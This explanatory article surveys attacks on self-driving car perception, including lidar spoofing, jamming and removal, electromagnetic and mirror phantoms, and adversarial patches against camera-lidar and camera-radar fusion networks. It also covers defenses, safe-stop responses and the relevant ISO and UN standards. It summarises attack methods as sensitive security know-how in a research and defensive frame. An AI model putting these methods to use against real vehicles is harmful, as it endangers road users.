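Newer lidars make attacks harder by varying the timing of their pulses or giving each pulse a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), existing attacks can still succeed more than 35% of the time against random timing. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a removal attack that floods the sensor with rapid pulses, so it doesn't need to synchronise with the lidar. The built-in protections were meant to stop lidars from interfering with one another. *Neural Reconstruction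 of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that such flooding leaves almost random noise, from which software can't recover the scene. The paper therefore proposes reconstructing the scan from the full light signal, before the lidar reduces it to points.

Some attacks on lidar don't need a laser. The abstract of a paper on PhantomLiDAR, in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025), describes using electromagnetic interference to manipulate a lidar's output. Mirrors can also create phantom objects by redirecting the lidar's pulses, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software to remove the resulting points.

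Hitting a small sensor on a moving car with a laser is difficult. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes equipment that tracks the lidar and aims the laser automatically, built to make attacks possible at high speed and long distance. The researchers also tried a removal attack on a real vehicle running Autoware, at night on a private road with a licensed person driving. They kept to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site.

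### Checks against time and physics

A real car blocks laser pulses, so the lidar should receive no echoes from directly behind it. A fake car made of a few false points casts no shadow of this kind. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes CARLO, a defense that checks for missing shadows. In tests by CARLO's designers, it reduced the average success rate of spoofing attacks from about 80% to 5.5%. Conversely, a shadow with nothing in front of it suggests that a real object has been removed from the lidar data.

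Software can also compare successive scans and flag a car that appears 10 metres ahead without having approached. To guard against attacks on the car's estimate of its own position, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the movement estimated from lidar with the movement estimated from motion sensors, which a laser can't affect.

Similar checks can protect a camera. If a stop sign vanishes but its pole stays in view, the software can keep the sign on its list. Cars that remember signs already do a simple version of this. The software can also check how a pedestrian's shape changes as the car approaches, because a picture laid flat on the road changes shape differently from a standing person.

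These checks take little computing time, but those that compare frames have to wait for several frames. Ten frames at 30 frames a second take a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. The checks may also reject something real but unusual, such as a child who runs out from behind a van and doesn't appear in earlier frames.

An attacker who knows the rules can try to obey them. The tracker-hijacking attack keeps the movement of its false box within the tracker's limits. A cardboard figure casts a proper lidar shadow and appears in every frame. But each extra rule leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, and faking a consistent object for two seconds is harder than faking one for a single frame.

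### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion lets the car compare camera data with data from a different type of sensor. The fusion method determines how an error in one sensor reaches the planner.

In early fusion, software combines raw or lightly processed data, for example by attaching lidar distances to the matching pixels, and one network processes the result. In mid-level fusion, each sensor's data goes through its own network, which turns it into features, and another network merges the features. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software compares the detectors' lists of objects.

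Early fusion can combine weak evidence from several sensors, even when no single detector would report it. The sensors must be precisely aligned, though. If the camera and lidar are misaligned by one degree, a point 40 metres away appears 70 centimetres from its true position. Late fusion is easier to inspect and can keep working if one detector fails, but it loses any evidence that falls below a detector's threshold.

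When the sensors disagree in late fusion, engineers have to decide which to believe. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of objects and reports a phantom 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| The car reacts if | Misses | Phantoms | Attacker hides an object from one sensor | Attacker adds a phantom to one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors detects it | 0.01% | 2% | usually still reacts | reacts to the phantom |
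| both of two sensors detect it | 2% | 0.01% | misses the object | usually ignores it |
| at least two of three detect it | 0.03% | 0.03% | usually still reacts | usually ignores it |

With two sensors, one corrupted sensor can make the car miss a real object if the car requires both to detect it, or report a false one if the car accepts a detection from either. A third sensor helps if the sensors fail for different reasons. Heavy fog can affect both camera and lidar, so real error rates would be higher than estimates that assume the sensors fail independently.

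To estimate distance, software often weights each sensor's reading by its precision, as a Kalman filter does. If a camera puts a car at 40 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and radar puts it at 25 metres with a typical error of 0.5 metres, the usual weighting gives 25.2 metres. That estimate is good if the radar is working, but not if an attacker has shifted its reading. The 15-metre gap is almost four times what the two sensors' typical errors would produce, so the software should treat it as a warning instead of just averaging the readings.

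### Can one corrupted sensor mislead the rest?

In learned fusion, the network learns how much to rely on each sensor from training data, which usually contain few attacks. Engineers cannot read the result as an explicit rule.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested six networks that combine cameras and lidar through early or mid-level fusion. Lidar clearly helped in ordinary conditions. In the scenes they used, the six networks scored 0.72 to 0.89 mAP, compared with 0.52 for a camera-only network.

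The researchers then changed only the camera images and left the lidar data alone. A patch on a target object cut the camera-lidar network's average confidence score for that object from 0.73 to 0.16, while the camera-only network's score fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Lidar gave surprisingly little protection, even though its data still showed the object, because the false camera features had spread into the merged features.

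A patch on the road strongly affected only two of the six networks. It lowered mAP from 0.82 to 0.35 in one and from 0.89 to 0.55 in the other, and made both miss nearby objects of every type. Changes to the background had little influence on the other four, so they were almost unaffected, which shows that a network's design matters as much as the number of sensors.

The attacker needed full knowledge of the network. For a physical test on a closed road, Cheng and colleagues photographed people with a printed patch, then inserted the photos into recordings whose lidar data showed people in similar places. The average score for three pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. No car drove past the patch, and the team didn't attack late fusion, where a separate lidar detector could still have reported the pedestrians.

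Radar didn't compensate for poor camera images either. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five networks with blurred or distorted camera images and, separately, with false or missing radar points. In one network that estimates distance, the strongest vertical blur raised the average error from 2.0 to 10.4 metres. Tripling the radar's distance readings, or introducing an error of similar size, raised it only to 2.3 metres.

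For object detection, strong blur cut the mAP of a network called CRN from 0.47 to about 0.35. This may understate the damage, because the team altered only the front camera's images. The score stopped falling at about 0.35 under nearly every kind of strong blur, probably because the front view had become almost useless and the remaining score came from the other cameras.

Zhou and colleagues describe the networks as fairly robust to radar attacks, since removing 70% of the radar points hardly changed CRN's score. But a network that performs almost as well without most of its radar data probably gains little from working radar. The team suggests estimating each sensor's current reliability and relying less on any sensor that seems to have failed.

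Attackers can also target several sensors at once, as with the specially shaped traffic cone that both camera and lidar missed. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, simulated a combined infrared and lidar attack that created a phantom object in both sensors. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 16 propose fusion as a defense, often without testing it against the attack in question, and only a few attack a fused system. Fusion makes many attacks harder, but there is much less evidence for it than people tend to assume.

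### The dispute over camera-only cars

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. In August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching a human driver. He argued that a car meant to be far safer than a person needs more, because with weak sensors its safety "flattens out way too early". Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* reports his example from a dust storm in Phoenix, where lidar identified a pedestrian when the cameras could barely see anything. Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before combining the results, so the sensors do more than serve as backups for one another.

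In 2019, Elon Musk dismissed lidar as expensive and unnecessary. In 2025, he wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because their readings can conflict with those from the cameras, and the car then has to select which to use. He said Tesla had turned off its radars for this reason.

Musk is right that disagreement between sensors is an engineering problem. Ordinary car radar has trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a metal sign, and a car that responds to every such echo will brake unnecessarily. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that simply adding radar to a network may achieve little.

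But removing a sensor removes the disagreement without making the remaining sensor more accurate. If a camera misses a pedestrian in dust and lidar detects them, the conflict is a sign that something is wrong and a reason for the car to slow down. A camera-only car has to detect the poor image by itself, which Tesla's system failed to do in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Switching to cameras also did not immediately end phantom braking, since some of the complaints coincided with the change.

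Experience on the road also favours Waymo, which has driven 220 million miles without a human driver to Tesla's 380,000, according to Carscoops. But the companies also differ in their maps, software and service areas, so the gap doesn't measure the value of lidar. A camera-only car is cheaper and can't be misled by an attack on lidar, but those seem weak reasons for a driverless car to give up a sensor that works in the dark.

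### Slowing down or stopping

A car that detects a fault or an attack needs a safe response. Engineers call the goal a minimal risk condition, usually a stable stop where the car is unlikely to cause a crash. At level 2 the driver takes over, but at level 4 the car has to reach that condition alone, perhaps with unreliable sensors.

Slowing down is often the best first step because a slower car can detect things later and still stop in time. With the same half-second delay and firm braking as before, a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 from 30 km/h. If a patch hid a pedestrian until the car was 15 metres away, the car could still stop in time at the lower speed.

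A separate emergency braking system can serve as a backup when the main driving system fails, as Volvo's simulations of the Uber crash suggest, but it must not depend on the same bad data. In the Toyota test of the "Dirty Road" attack, automatic braking never activated.

Stopping or pulling over can also do harm. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. During a power cut there in December 2025, Waymo cars added to the congestion by waiting at dark traffic lights for remote staff to confirm what to do.

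If any suspicious pattern makes the car stop, an attacker who knows this can block a street on purpose without having to fool the detector in a particular way. False alarms are also likely to far outnumber attacks. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours a year and meets ten attacks, and its attack detector, perhaps one like AD², raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Even if the detector catches every attack, about 99% of its alarms are false. A graded response makes more sense than an immediate stop. The car could slow slightly, check its other sensors, and stop only if the problem lasts or it can no longer see far enough ahead.

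### What the standards require

Three documents cover most of this ground, and which one applies depends partly on whether anyone meant to cause the error.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022. It covers systems that have no broken parts but still aren't good enough for the situation. Makers who follow it must identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, test the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep watching for new problems once the cars are on the road. The standard covers an advert that happens to look like a pedestrian, but not cybersecurity threats.

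ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers those threats throughout a vehicle's life. Makers list what an attacker might target and how, then rate the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack. They can reduce a risk, avoid it by changing the design, share it with another company, or accept it with a stated reason. A printed patch would rate as more feasible because it is cheap and requires no access to the car, but the rating would drop if the attacker needed to know the neural network. The standard doesn't prescribe particular defenses.

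Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union, where it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber risk management system before it can get a vehicle type approved. It must also assess the risks to that vehicle, test its security measures, monitor for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, and NHTSA's own cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

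None of the three explicitly requires a test against adversarial examples. Regulation 155 comes closest, because it lists interference with sensors as a threat and requires tests of the protections the maker chooses. An approval authority can ask for evidence that the defense works if the maker's risk assessment names adversarial patches as a serious threat, but the maker may not have to test any patches if the assessment rates them as unlikely.
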